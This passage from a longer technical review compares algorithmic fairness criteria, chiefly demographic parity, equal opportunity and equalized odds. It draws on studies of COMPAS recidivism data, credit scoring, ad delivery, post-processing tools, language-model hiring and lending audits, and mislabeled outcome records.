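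For each of the three objectives, the training method computes the direction of weight change that would reduce it fastest, then combines these into one direction that should reduce all three. Liu and Vicente started with five random models, added slightly altered copies, improved each model this way and discarded any that another model dominated. They repeated this until they had 1,500 models or had taken 1,000 steps from any starting point.

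The data came from ProPublica's COMPAS files, and the features were gender, age, prior offenses and the current charge. Liu and Vicente counted not reoffending as the positive outcome, so a false negative is someone the model wrongly predicts will reoffend. White defendants had the higher base rate by this definition, 60.9% compared with 47.7% for Black defendants, so they correspond to group A.

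Liu and Vicente name ProPublica's violent-reoffending file as their source, but their counts, 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants, match ProPublica's sample for reoffending of any kind. ProPublica's violent-reoffending sample had 1,918 Black and 1,459 white defendants.

### What Liu and Vicente found

The three-objective run produced a different pattern at each level of accuracy:

- At low accuracy, a single point minimized both fairness proxies.
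- At medium accuracy, there was a small Pareto front between them, so reducing one proxy meant increasing the other.
- At high accuracy, the two proxies rose together as accuracy increased.

Liu and Vicente concluded from the shared minimum that there is "indeed no conflict between disparate impact and equal opportunity." They argued that the two gaps rise together because the equal opportunity gap is by definition a component of the disparate impact gap.

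They reached a similar conclusion about parity by gender and parity by race in the Adult income data, because reducing one gap did not prevent reducing the other. They acknowledged that other data sets might behave differently.

### Why a shared minimum does not rule out conflict

Two objectives conflict if no available model minimizes both. By this definition, parity and equal opportunity never conflict when every classifier is available. For any data and base rates, a classifier that selects everyone has a selection rate and a true positive rate of 100% in both groups, so both gaps are zero.

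When base rates differ, no classifier can satisfy both parity and equalized odds and still predict better than chance. But selecting everyone satisfies both, so the same test would show no conflict between them. The test therefore cannot establish that two other criteria are compatible in any useful sense.

Other researchers treat constant classifiers, which put everyone in one class, as a technicality. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) uses them to show that its fairness constraints always have at least one solution. Zafar and colleagues call such a classifier "dumb" and set it aside as an exception to the impossibility theorems.

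In the COMPAS data, predicting that nobody will reoffend is correct for 53% of defendants and makes both of Liu and Vicente's proxies exactly zero. The proxies' shared minimum may be a better model than this, since parity and equal opportunity can both hold for a classifier that beats chance. But the existence of a shared minimum does not show that the model there is any better than predicting that nobody will reoffend.

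A more useful test is whether one model can minimize both gaps at a required level of accuracy. The lender with 4,000 applicants in each group shows how the answer can change. The next table compares the model with the smallest true positive gap to the one with the smallest selection gap when both groups' rules can vary. If several models tie on one measure, the table uses the one with the smallest gap on the other.

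| Minimum accuracy | Model with the smallest true positive gap | Model with the smallest selection gap |
|---|---|---|
| 69.8% (the maximum) | TPR gap 33.3 points, selection gap 31.3 | The same model |
| 69% | TPR gap 10.4 points, selection gap 13.2 | TPR gap 10.6 points, selection gap 13.0 |
| 67% | TPR gap 0, selection gap 2.8 points | TPR gap 5.5 points, selection gap 0 |
| 65.6% or less | Both gaps 0 | The same model |

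At 69% accuracy, the lender loses almost nothing on one criterion by optimizing for the other. At 67%, it can eliminate either gap but not both. It can eliminate both only if it accepts an accuracy of 65.6% or less. Liu and Vicente found the same three patterns, the second of which is a conflict between the criteria.

### Why the gaps rise together at high accuracy

The two gaps move together when the terms of the selection gap have the same sign, as they did in the COMPAS data. The terms can also cancel, so the component argument does not show that the gaps must move together.

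Zafar and colleagues trained an ordinary logistic regression on the same 5,278 defendants. Among those who did not reoffend, it wrongly predicted that 35% of Black defendants and 17% of white defendants would. Among those who did reoffend, it wrongly predicted that 31% of Black defendants and 61% of white defendants would not.

Those rates imply a selection gap of 27.2 points in favor of white defendants. Of this, 11.0 points come from unequal true positive rates, 11.7 from unequal false positive rates and 4.5 from the difference in base rates. Since all three terms favor the same group, shrinking the true positive gap also shrinks the selection gap unless another term grows.

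*Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (2022) also shows that when one group has both a higher true positive rate and a higher false positive rate, smooth approximations of parity and equalized odds have equivalent effects on how each training example influences the model. A designer who starts with such a model may therefore see little difference between the criteria at first.

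### A possible explanation for the small front

The agreement ends when one criterion is satisfied and the other is not. Suppose the lender keeps group A's rule fixed and gradually loosens the threshold for group B. Both gaps shrink until B's true positive rate reaches 50%. At that point the lender satisfies equal opportunity, but a selection gap of 6.25 points remains.

If the lender loosens the threshold further, the selection gap keeps shrinking, but repayers in group B now have a better chance of approval. The selection gap closes when B's true positive rate reaches 56%. Between 50% and 56%, the lender can reduce one gap only by increasing the other. Beyond 56%, both gaps grow.

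Something similar may have produced the small front in the COMPAS experiment. With equal error rates and a signal of about 0.3, the 13.2-point difference in base rates would create a selection gap of only 4 points, so a front between the two criteria should be short.

This is an interpretation, because Liu and Vicente do not explain the front. Their classifier also did not use race, so unlike the lender, it could not set a separate threshold for each group. Random variation in the training method, or differences between the proxies and the true gaps, could also have contributed.

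### How well the proxies track the real gaps

When Liu and Vicente optimized only for accuracy and the false negative proxy, their most accurate model had false negative rates of 35% for Black defendants and 17.5% for white defendants. Reducing the proxy to zero changed these to 28% and 23%, which narrowed the gap from 17.5 points to 5. They suggest that a gap remained because there was too little data to estimate the covariance well.

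The formula itself is probably another reason, and more data would not fix it. The formula compares the average shortfall across all members of each group, counting people who reoffended as zero. People who did not reoffend make up a smaller share of Black defendants than of white defendants (47.7% compared with 60.9%), so their average shortfall has to be 1.28 times as large among Black defendants for the groups' averages to be equal. If the people whom the model wrongly rejects fall short by the same average distance in both groups, the false negative rate will also be 1.28 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was about 1.22.

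A classifier that rejects everyone is a more extreme example. Its false negative rate is 100% in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity, but the proxy is above zero whenever the base rates differ.

The parity proxy can also fail in the other direction, by being zero when the groups' selection rates differ. Suppose half of group A has a score of 1 and half has −1, while 10% of group B has a score of 9 and 90% has −1. Both groups average zero, so the proxy is zero, but the classifier selects 50% of group A and 10% of group B. Liu and Vicente found that the proxy rose with the actual selection gap in the Adult data, so it can work well enough in practice. Still, a model that minimises both proxies may not minimise both gaps.

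Liu and Vicente also trained and tested their COMPAS models on the same people because they had so little data. For the Adult data, they set aside 30% of the people for testing. The COMPAS results therefore describe the trade-offs among models fitted to those 5,278 defendants, and the gaps could be different for other defendants.

### Ways to combine the criteria

A designer who wants accuracy, parity and equal opportunity has to decide how to weigh them, and each method builds in a different assumption.

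| Method | What the designer does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Adds the objectives together, each multiplied by a weight | A fixed exchange rate between the objectives |
| Constraint | Sets a maximum for each gap and then maximizes accuracy | That the designer knows the right limits in advance |
| Strict priority | Optimizes one objective and uses the next only to break ties | That no gain on a lower objective justifies any loss on a higher one |
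| Full front | Finds many undominated models and lets someone choose | That the search finds good models and the right person chooses |

Weighted sums are easy to use with ordinary training methods. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes them as the dominant approach in deep learning, because evolutionary searches for a whole Pareto front scale poorly to large neural networks. The survey also cites an experiment in which equal weights on three objectives worked well.

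However, a small change in the weights can have a large effect. Suppose the lender keeps group A's rule fixed and chooses group B's threshold to minimize the weighted sum of the two gaps. With equal weights, the sum is 6.25 points under equal opportunity and 5.98 under parity, so the lender chooses parity. Increasing the weight on the true positive gap by 5% makes the lender choose equal opportunity instead. No weights would make the lender choose a threshold between the two, even though moving from any of those thresholds can't narrow one gap without widening the other.

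**Constraints** avoid the need for an exchange rate, and a designer can trace out a front by trying many different limits. Liu and Vicente compared their method with one that limits the covariance, and found that 70% to 80% of the models the covariance-limiting method produced were dominated by others. That method could not produce any reasonable trade-offs with the false negative proxy, because the proxy is not convex.

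Jiang and Dobriban avoid these proxies by working directly with each group's error rates. Predictive parity is not linear in those rates, so to include it they choose a target precision, require each group's precision to be within half the tolerance of that target, and solve the resulting linear program. They repeat this for a range of targets and keep the best result. On COMPAS and US income data, their method approximately satisfied parity, equalized odds and predictive parity at once, with close to the smallest possible loss of accuracy.

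Under **strict priority**, the order of the objectives matters a lot. If the lender puts accuracy first, only one model is the most accurate, so neither fairness criterion has any effect. If it puts equal opportunity first and accuracy second, it gets 68.1% of decisions right, but a selection gap of 5.25 points remains. Adding parity as a third priority changes nothing, because the first two already determine the model.

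*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives priority to fairness in both a policy's actions and their outcomes. It first finds the policies for which no alternative is better on both, then chooses the best of these. If the lender used this method with parity and equal opportunity, the first step would leave only models with neither gap, since a constant classifier has neither. This would be the same as requiring both criteria exactly, and the lender's accuracy would be 65.6%.

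The full front lets decision makers see the trade-offs before they pick a point based on the level of fairness they want or the law requires. In Lehigh University's *Fairer Trade-offs*, Vicente describes this as the aim of the work with Liu.

However, the front depends on which models the search considers. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) points out that methods such as the stochastic multi-gradient algorithm do not guarantee the best trade-offs among all possible classifiers. A conflict between two criteria on such a front could disappear with a different kind of model. Someone must still choose a point on the front, and an automatic rule for choosing it again relies on assumptions about how to compare the objectives.

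### Later attempts to optimize both

A month after Liu and Vicente posted the first version of their paper in August 2020, a similar experiment had less encouraging results. In *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks for accuracy, parity and equal opportunity on four data sets. Instead of covariance, they used a smooth curve that is zero for scores below the threshold and approaches 1 for scores well above it, which comes closer to counting how many people the classifier selects.

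They also added a penalty for inaccuracy to each fairness objective, because otherwise training could reach perfect fairness with a constant classifier. They used validation data to choose the model on each front closest to an ideal point, then tested it on separate data.

On the Adult data and a set of celebrity photo attributes, training for both criteria worked almost as well as training for one. On COMPAS, the joint model did well on equal opportunity but not on parity, and it performed poorly on Dutch census data. Padh and colleagues attribute this to a theorem that parity and criteria based on error rates cannot both hold when base rates differ. That claim is too broad, because parity and equal opportunity can both hold even then. More likely, meeting both would have reduced accuracy more than their training and selection methods allowed.

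*A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework for Complex Fairness Objective Landscapes* (Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) describes searches for fair models that varied training settings, such as the depth of a decision tree. Some searches combined predictive performance with one fairness measure, and others with four, including parity and equal opportunity.

For random forests on COMPAS, searching for a small selection gap produced a model with a smaller true positive gap than searching for a small true positive gap directly. An exhaustive search could not produce this result at the same level of performance, since it would find the best model for whichever gap it minimized. The direct search therefore missed a good model, and Robertson and colleagues trace the result to that one model. Compared with a slightly more accurate model, it reduced the selection gap from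 7 points to 4 and the true positive gap from 2 points to 1. This is consistent with Liu and Vicente's finding that the gaps can shrink together as accuracy falls.

The framework is meant to help people with different priorities compare the trade-offs and choose a model. Robertson and colleagues caution that it depends on a good range of training settings and on honest participation.

*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) uses an evolutionary search to decide how much each training example should count. It optimises predictive performance alongside either parity or the difference in false negative rates, but doesn't test the two fairness criteria together. The evolved weights produced better trade-offs between performance and fairness than equal weights or weights from a fixed formula, and the improvement was larger for parity. A method may therefore help more with one criterion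 than with the other.

*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) nests one optimization problem inside another (a bilevel approach) and uses a fairness measure to guide the choice among Pareto-optimal models. PyPI's *Fairness oriented Multi-objective Optimization* describes a toolkit for optimizing any combination of performance and fairness measures, including parity and differences in false negative rates. A designer can use it to look for a conflict between the two criteria at the accuracy an application needs.

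## Experiments that enforce one criterion and measure the other

Developers rarely optimize for parity and equal opportunity together. More often, they adjust the model to meet one criterion and accept whatever happens to the other. If the same group is behind on both measures, closing one gap usually narrows the other. Otherwise, closing one gap can widen the other or create one where there was none.

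### Before, during and after training

A developer can enforce a criterion at three stages. Pre-processing changes the training data, for example by giving some records more weight or by altering attributes, as Feldman and colleagues' repair does. In-processing changes the training itself. In adversarial debiasing, for example, a second model predicts each person's group from the first model's predictions, and the training penalizes the first model whenever the second is right. Post-processing leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts its decisions, usually by setting a separate threshold for each group.

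Pre-processing and in-processing require access to the training pipeline, which a company that buys its model from a vendor often lacks. Post-processing uses the model's outputs instead, but the decision maker has to know each applicant's group.

Most tools enforce one criterion at a time. ThresholdOptimizer, the post-processing tool in the open-source library Fairlearn, takes a single constraint, such as parity or equalized odds. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), which proposes standard information sheets for mitigation methods, describes a pre-processing method with three adjustable goals, which are parity, accuracy and keeping information in the data, but none for true positive rates.

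Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, rescores each candidate as if they belonged to the advantaged group and flags any decision that changes. Correcting the flagged decisions raised the disparate impact ratio substantially, but not to parity. Barach attributes the remaining gap to qualifications such as education, which are still correlated with group membership. The groups' base rates also differ. In the Adult data, 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women had high incomes, so even a perfect predictor would have a ratio of only 0.36.

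### Credit scores and a lender's profit

Hardt and colleagues made an early comparison of the criteria in 2016, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. They compared Asian, white, Hispanic and Black borrowers, and defined a defaulter as anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next 18 to 24 months. Their hypothetical lender breaks even on a group of borrowers if 82% of them repay, so approving a defaulter costs it 4.6 times as much as rejecting someone who would repay. They worked out the most profitable rule under each criterion.

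| Rule | Share of maximum profit | Chance of approval for people who would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each group | 100% | Much lower for Black borrowers |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% | Much lower for Black borrowers |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% | Equal |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% | Equal, but slightly lower overall |
| Parity | 69.8% | Higher for Black borrowers |

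Enforcing equal opportunity also reduced the differences in selection rates, because it moved each group's threshold part of the way from the most profitable level to the level that parity requires. Enforcing parity moved the thresholds past the levels that equal opportunity requires, so Black borrowers who would repay went from having the lowest chance of approval to the highest. The lender with 4,000 applicants in each group showed the same pattern on a smaller scale.

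Equalized odds costs the lender more than equal opportunity because the scores predict default better for white borrowers, and only equal opportunity lets the lender use that extra accuracy to avoid lending to white borrowers who would default.

These profit figures depend heavily on how Hardt and colleagues defined default, and a real lender's losses could be quite different. At a credit score of 620, about 18% of people default on at least one of their accounts, but only about 2% default on a given new loan. Hardt and colleagues used the broader definition because it makes the differences between the criteria easier to see.

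Later work supports the order of the costs more than their amounts. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) also found that parity generally costs more than equal opportunity. But with an interest rate of 10% and a loss of 70% on each default, all of its models lost money. A model that ignored the protected attributes lost $154,000, compared with $180,000 for the baseline, and had smaller fairness gaps.

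*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology company, examines the effect of adding race and gender to the company's risk model, a change that enforces neither criterion. The change would make the model's scores more accurate for each group. It would also lower the approval rate for Black borrowers by more than 3 percentage points and raise it by about 1 point for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

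### Simulated advertising with equal and unequal base rates

A simulation can vary the base rates, which are fixed in the credit data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) includes a simulation of a platform that decides who sees an advertisement for something like a job or an apartment. Baumann and three coauthors first published it in 2024. The positive outcome is a click. The platform knows how likely each of 1,000 men and 1,000 women is to click, and it shows a user the advertisement if it expects to earn more from doing so than from using the space for something else.

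In one scenario, men and women are equally likely to click, but other advertisers pay more to reach women, so the platform shows the advertisement to fewer women. Enforcing any one of the criteria then satisfies all of them, at the same cost. This happens because men and women have the same distribution of click probabilities, not just the same base rate, so equalizing any of the rates leads to the same threshold for both.

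Equality does not necessarily help anyone in this scenario. If other advertisers pay enough to reach women, the platform's most profitable way to meet any of the criteria is to show the advertisement to nobody, which takes access away from men without helping women. Baumann prevents this by requiring the platform to show the advertisement as many times as it did before, so the platform loses profit instead of users losing access.

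In another scenario, women are less likely to click than men. Men click 4.8% of the time on average, and the average for women falls as low as 0.5%. The next table shows the expected rates when it is 0.5%, calculated from the simulation's click probabilities and payments.

| Rule | Men who see it | Women who see it | TPR, men | TPR, women | PPV, men | PPV, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No criterion | 16.1% | 1.7% | 97.5% | 97.1% | 28.9% | 27.8% |
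| Equal opportunity | 16.0% | 1.8% | 97.4% | 97.4% | 29.0% | 26.8% |
| Parity | 13.1% | 13.1% | 94.8% | Nearly 100% | 34.4% | 3.8% |

In Baumann's simulation, the platform nearly satisfies equal opportunity without enforcement, so enforcing it changes very little. Enforcement reduces the platform's earnings by about 0.01%, and the disparate impact ratio stays at 0.11, far below the four-fifths threshold.

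Parity causes a loss of about 4%. It also creates a 5-point gap in true positive rates, in favor of women, and a large gap in positive predictive values. Men who see the advertisement now click on it nine times as often as women who do.

True positive rates are high in this simulation because most users are very unlikely to click and a few are very likely to. A platform whose score identifies those few can reach nearly everyone who would click while showing the advertisement to few people. Enforcing either criterion would probably cost more with a less accurate score, and Baumann found that costs were much higher when base rates were higher and further apart.

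### Post-processing in eight domains

Narla's *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* tests ThresholdOptimizer in eight domains with a parity constraint and, separately, with an equalized odds constraint, but does not test equal opportunity. Two of the domains use the same law school records, so there are seven data sources. Narla trained logistic regression and gradient boosting models in every domain and applied the constraints to random forests in five.

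The next table shows the results for gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. All gaps are in percentage points. The error-rate gap covers both true and false positive rates.

| Data | Groups compared | Selection gap before and after the parity constraint | Error-rate gap before and after the equalized odds constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 85.7 → 57.1 | 100 → 65.9 |
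| US census income | Race | 30.2 → 37.3 | 76.7 → 41.7 |
| Law school | Race | 35.1 → 3.0 | 52.8 → 0.7 |
| Law school, prepared differently | Race | 34.2 → 1.4 | 51.8 → 1.6 |
| Consumer loans | Income | 2.4 → 1.8 | 5.3 → 4.9 |
| Agricultural loans | Type of business | 0.9 → 3.1 | 7.3 → 17.7 |
| Health care use (MEPS) | Race | 9.2 → 1.3 | 5.6 → 3.9 |
| Student math results | Sex | 23.7 → 21.5 | 31.4 → 11.4 |

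Across all three kinds of model, the parity constraint narrowed the selection gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap started above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where the gap started below 5 points. Narla therefore recommends measuring the gap before deciding whether to apply a constraint.

Enforcing one criterion can also work much better than enforcing the other on the same data. On the student data, the equalized odds constraint cut the error-rate gap by 64%, while the parity constraint cut the selection gap by only 9%. For logistic regression on the health care data, the equalized odds constraint cut the error-rate gap by 12%, and the parity constraint cut the selection gap by 81%.

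These percentages do not show that meeting one criterion made the other harder to meet, because Narla measured each constraint against its own gap. Chance may explain part of the difference in the student data, which covers only 395 students. If Narla held back a fifth of them for testing, as with the COMPAS data, a single student would change the selection rate for one sex by two or three percentage points.

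#### The effect of equalized odds on selection ratios

In the census data, Narla measured how the equalized odds constraint changed selection rates. Before the constraint, gradient boosting selected five racial groups at less than four-fifths of the rate for white respondents. Afterwards, four of the five were above that threshold. The ratio rose from 0.72 to 0.83 for Black respondents and from 0.70 to 0.92 for multiracial respondents. The lowest ratio, for respondents in the "Other" category, rose from 0.42 to just under 0.8.

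The constraint may not account for all of the increase in the ratio. ThresholdOptimizer chose thresholds to maximize balanced accuracy, which weights the true positive and true negative rates equally, whereas the original models used a default threshold. When positives are in the minority, switching to balanced accuracy tends to increase the number of people selected, which can raise the ratio by itself. Narla acknowledges that the before-and-after comparisons combine the two changes.

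The agricultural loans show that the ratio between two groups can approach parity while the gap across all groups grows. The models predict default, so "selected" means flagged as a likely defaulter. After the parity constraint, the ratio of selection rates between partnerships and corporations moved from 0.65 to 1.04. But across all types of business, the gap between the highest and lowest rates grew from 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points. The model flagged about 2% of each type before the constraint and 16% to 19% afterwards, although only 5% of borrowers default.

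The consumer loans had a similar problem. The model originally flagged borrowers in the lowest income quartile 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. The constraint brought this ratio to 0.97, but the model now flagged about 40% of borrowers in every quartile, twice the actual default rate. It therefore flagged more low-income borrowers than before.

#### Small groups and reused training data

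The COMPAS figures in the table are so large because the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates, and even very small groups are included. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people reduces the original error-rate gap for gradient boosting from 100 points to 29.6.

Excluding small groups can change whether a constraint appears to work. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the parity constraint seemed to widen the selection gap from 54.5 points to 71.4. Among groups with at least 30 people, it narrowed the gap from 38.5 points to 18.7. With small groups excluded, the constraint helped in 13 of the 14 cases with large initial gaps.

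The remaining exception was a random forest trained on the student data. Random forests fit their training data almost perfectly, so thresholds chosen on that data work poorly for new people. When Narla chose the thresholds on separate data, the constraint cut the selection gap from 23.5 points to 0.7, whereas with the original method the gap had grown to 36.3.

Results can also depend on when a developer applies the constraint. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) enforced parity during training and found that this ranked best for fairness in all 16 simulated scenarios. The ranking partly follows from the setup, because one of the fairness measures was the selection gap that the constraint minimizes.

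### Language models in hiring and lending

Many recent experiments test language models that evaluate job or loan applicants. Most measure only selection rates, according to *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026). But in *Accept or Deny?*, a lending study, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) measure the gaps between men and women in both selection rates and true positive rates. They gave ten open models loan records from Germany, Ghana and the United States, written out as text, and asked each to predict the outcome.

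With the records in a standard data format and no worked examples in the prompt, the 30 combinations of model and country gave these results:

| Selection gap and true positive gap | Number of combinations |
|---|---|
| Both favor the same sex | 14 |
| Each favors a different sex | 3 |
| No selection gap, but a true positive gap | 4 |
| Neither gap | 9 |

When the models had neither gap, it was often because they approved or rejected everyone. With this format, none of them beat an ordinary logistic regression.

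Results on the two criteria differed most clearly for Google's Gemma-2-9b-it on the US data. Its approval rate was 4 percentage points higher for women than for men, but 13 points higher for qualified men than for qualified women. An audit of selection rates alone would have missed the disadvantage for qualified women.

However, the disagreement could easily be due to chance. When Azime and colleagues replaced the model with random decisions, the selection gap in the US data was 4 points and the true positive gap was 35 points. True positive rates are calculated only from qualified people, so they vary more by chance than selection rates do. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

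#### Why matched applications cannot separate the criteria

Other tests use matched applications, which are identical except for details such as the applicant's name. Both groups then have the same qualifications, so the base-rate term of the selection gap is zero. If the model makes the same decision on both versions of every application, it meets parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds all at once.

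*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found almost no difference in approval rates in a mortgage test with 1,500 matched pairs. The model approved 27.27% of applications with typically white names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 favoring the white name and 10 the Black name.

*AgentFairBench* (2026) tested language models acting as agents and found a disparate impact ratio below 0.8 in one of 34 comparisons. In that hiring test, a Sonnet model selected 50.0% of profiles with names typical of white men and 64.6% of those with names typical of Black women, a ratio of 0.77. The test used only 24 invented profiles, so it is weak evidence of how a deployed system would treat real applicants.

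Castleman and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on two kinds of résumé pairs. In one kind, the two candidates were equally qualified and differed only in signs of race and gender. When the models had to choose a candidate, they picked white men least often overall, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference. Every candidate in these pairs met the job's requirements, so any gap in selection rates was also a gap in true positive rates.

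In the other kind of pair, one candidate was better qualified, and the models made mistakes at similar rates regardless of the candidates' race and gender. The differences between groups therefore appeared mainly when the candidates were equally qualified.

Some researchers deliberately make the groups equally qualified. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) trains a résumé-scoring tool on data in which the true scores are balanced between men and women, so the proportion of each in the shortlist can serve as a measure of fairness. With real applicants, this measure works only if the groups are equally qualified. A model that ignores names could pass every matched test and still fail the four-fifths rule when base rates differ.

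In *FairLens* (2026), a test of models that process images and text, disparities also looked larger or smaller depending on whether they were measured as gaps or ratios. In a health care task, one model gave an adverse outcome to 0.1% of Asian people and 0.9% of Black people, a gap of 0.8 points but a ratio of nine. Another model had a gap of 11.8 points between men and women but a ratio of 1.3.

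### When closing one gap helps the other

Loosening a group's threshold raises both its selection rate and its true positive rate, and tightening it lowers both. How closing one gap affects the other therefore depends on which group starts behind on each measure.

| Starting point | Example | Closing the true positive gap | Closing the selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same group is behind on both | Credit scores | Narrows the selection gap | Narrows the true positive gap, then may reverse it |
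| One group is behind on selection only | Advertising simulation | Changes little | Creates a true positive gap |
| A different group is behind on each | Gemma-2-9b-it on US loans | Would widen the selection gap | Would widen the true positive gap |

The last row is a prediction, since Azime and colleagues did not adjust the model's decisions. To close the true positive gap, a lender would have to approve more women or fewer men, although the model already approves women at a higher rate. To close the selection gap, the lender would have to approve fewer women or more men, which would put qualified women further behind qualified men.

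Liu and Vicente's most accurate COMPAS models belong in the first row, so their two gaps shrank together. An auditor can tell which row applies by measuring both gaps before choosing a constraint. The table assumes that the developer changes only thresholds. Retraining can also change how a model ranks people within each group, so it could narrow both gaps even in the last row.

The effect of enforcing equalized odds is easier to predict, because only the base-rate term of the selection gap remains. The gap narrows only if that term is smaller than the original gap. For example, if base rates differ by 20 points and the classifier's signal is 0.5 in both groups, equalized odds leaves a selection gap of 10 points. A model that started with a gap of 25 points would move closer to parity, while one that started with a gap of 3 points would move further away.

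## When the recorded outcomes are biased or missing

The examples so far treat the recorded outcomes as correct and complete. Measured base rates and true positive rates depend on those records, but selection rates do not. If the records are wrong, two equally qualified groups can appear to have different base rates, and the impossibility theorems then apply to the recorded rates but not to the true ones.

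### Two assumptions about the data

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, separate the qualities a decision maker cares about from the data that stand in for them. A college may want students with grit, for example, but it sees only their answers to a survey about grit. Nobody can observe grit directly, so anyone who judges the college's decisions has to assume something about how the survey relates to it. Friedler and colleagues name two such assumptions:

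- **"What you see is what you get"** means that the data show people essentially as they are.
- **"We're all equal"** means that the groups are essentially alike in the qualities that matter, so any large difference in the data comes from the way the data arose.

If recorded outcomes differ between groups, the two assumptions contradict each other, as *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out.

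Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, work out which criterion each assumption supports. They object to a gap in selection rates when it is larger than the true gap in qualifications, which they call disparity amplification. They say an assumption supports a criterion if, under that assumption, the criterion prevents amplification and still allows a perfect predictor of the true outcome.

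The assumption that the groups are equally qualified supports parity, because any selection gap would then be amplification. If we instead assume that the records are accurate, that supports equalized odds, under which the selection gap cannot exceed the difference in base rates. Equal opportunity alone does not guarantee this limit. In an earlier example, an employer satisfied equal opportunity despite a 15-point selection gap between equally qualified groups.

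In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), Binns also traces disagreements about fairness to these assumptions, but pairs accurate records with calibration. Yeom and Tschantz object that a threshold can turn a small difference in calibrated scores into a large difference in decisions. If everyone in group A scores 0.51 and everyone in group B scores 0.49, a cutoff of 0.5 selects all of A and none of B.

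Either assumption can be wrong. Suppose the recorded base rates are 50% in A and 25% in B. If the records are right, enforcing parity limits the lender's accuracy to 87.5%, as before. If the records are wrong and the groups are equally qualified, a lender that predicts the records perfectly will meet equalized odds on those records while approving 50% of A and only 25% of B.

Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either assumption holds exactly in practice, so they also consider the case where only a fraction α of the recorded gap is real. Their test then limits the selection gap to α times the recorded gap, which means parity when α is 0. With a recorded gap of 25 points, an α of 0.4 would allow a selection gap of 10 points. The lender's earlier equal opportunity rule, with its selection gap of 6.25 points, passes if at least a quarter of the recorded gap is real. Amplification is still possible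 if α is set too high, but setting it too low reduces accuracy.

### Random mislabeling

In the earlier example with 4,000 people in each group, the lender had to discard information about group B to meet both criteria. Now suppose that group B actually has 2,000 qualified people, as many as group A, but the lender's records list a random half of them as unqualified, perhaps because a credit bureau failed to record their payments. The lender selects half of the truly qualified people and a quarter of the others.

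| Group B | True outcomes | Recorded outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified people selected | 1,000 | 500 |
| Unqualified people | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Unqualified people selected | 500 | 1,000 |
| Selection rate | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| True positive rate | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 33.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The true positive rate is the same in both columns because the mislabeling removes the same proportion of selected and rejected people from the qualified group. The recorded false positive rate is too high because the 1,000 mislabeled people count as unqualified, and the lender selected half of them.

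The recorded rates are the same ones that required a lottery before, but now the lender can use the same threshold as in group A. Half of the approved borrowers recorded as defaulters are in fact good borrowers. The two groups have identical confusion matrices when measured by true outcomes, so parity, equalized odds and predictive parity all hold. An auditor who had only the records would conclude that the lender fails equalized odds and predictive parity.

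Acting on that conclusion could hurt qualified people. Suppose that, measured against true outcomes, both groups have the ROC curve from the earlier example. If the lender tightened group B's threshold until its recorded false positive rate fell to 25%, the same as group A's, it would approve only 41% of B's qualified people instead of 50%.

### Mislabeling that depends on a person's features

Recorded true positive rates are reliable in this example only because the errors are random. Suppose a manager underrates people with unusual careers, and a model trained on those ratings learns to reject such people. The mislabeled people will then be concentrated among those the model rejects. In the next table, the decisions and the number of errors (1,000) are the same, but the errors affect different people.

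| Mislabeled people in group B | Recorded TPR | Recorded FPR | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 selected, 500 rejected (random) | 50% | 33.3% | 37.5% |
| 250 selected, 750 rejected | 75% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 750 selected, 250 rejected | 25% | 41.7% | 37.5% |

The true rate is 50% in every row, the same as in group A. In the second row, qualified people in B seem, from the records, to have a better chance than those in A, so enforcing equal opportunity would make it harder for them. In the third row, enforcing it would favor them. Only the selection rate is unaffected.

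Even random errors can distort the true positive rate if the records also list unqualified people as qualified. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) shows that the recorded true positive rate is then a weighted average of the actual true positive rate and the false positive rate. If the records listed a random quarter of A's unqualified people as qualified, 20% of A's recorded positives would be errors. The recorded true positive rate in A would be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 25%, or 45%.

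### Recovering the best classifier from biased records

A fairness constraint can sometimes undo the effect of biased records even when no one knows which records are wrong. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, assume that two groups have equal true base rates and that the best available classifier makes random errors at the same rate in both. The records for group A are accurate, but some people in group B are missing from the data or mislabeled. They ask when training on these records with a fairness constraint still produces the best classifier.

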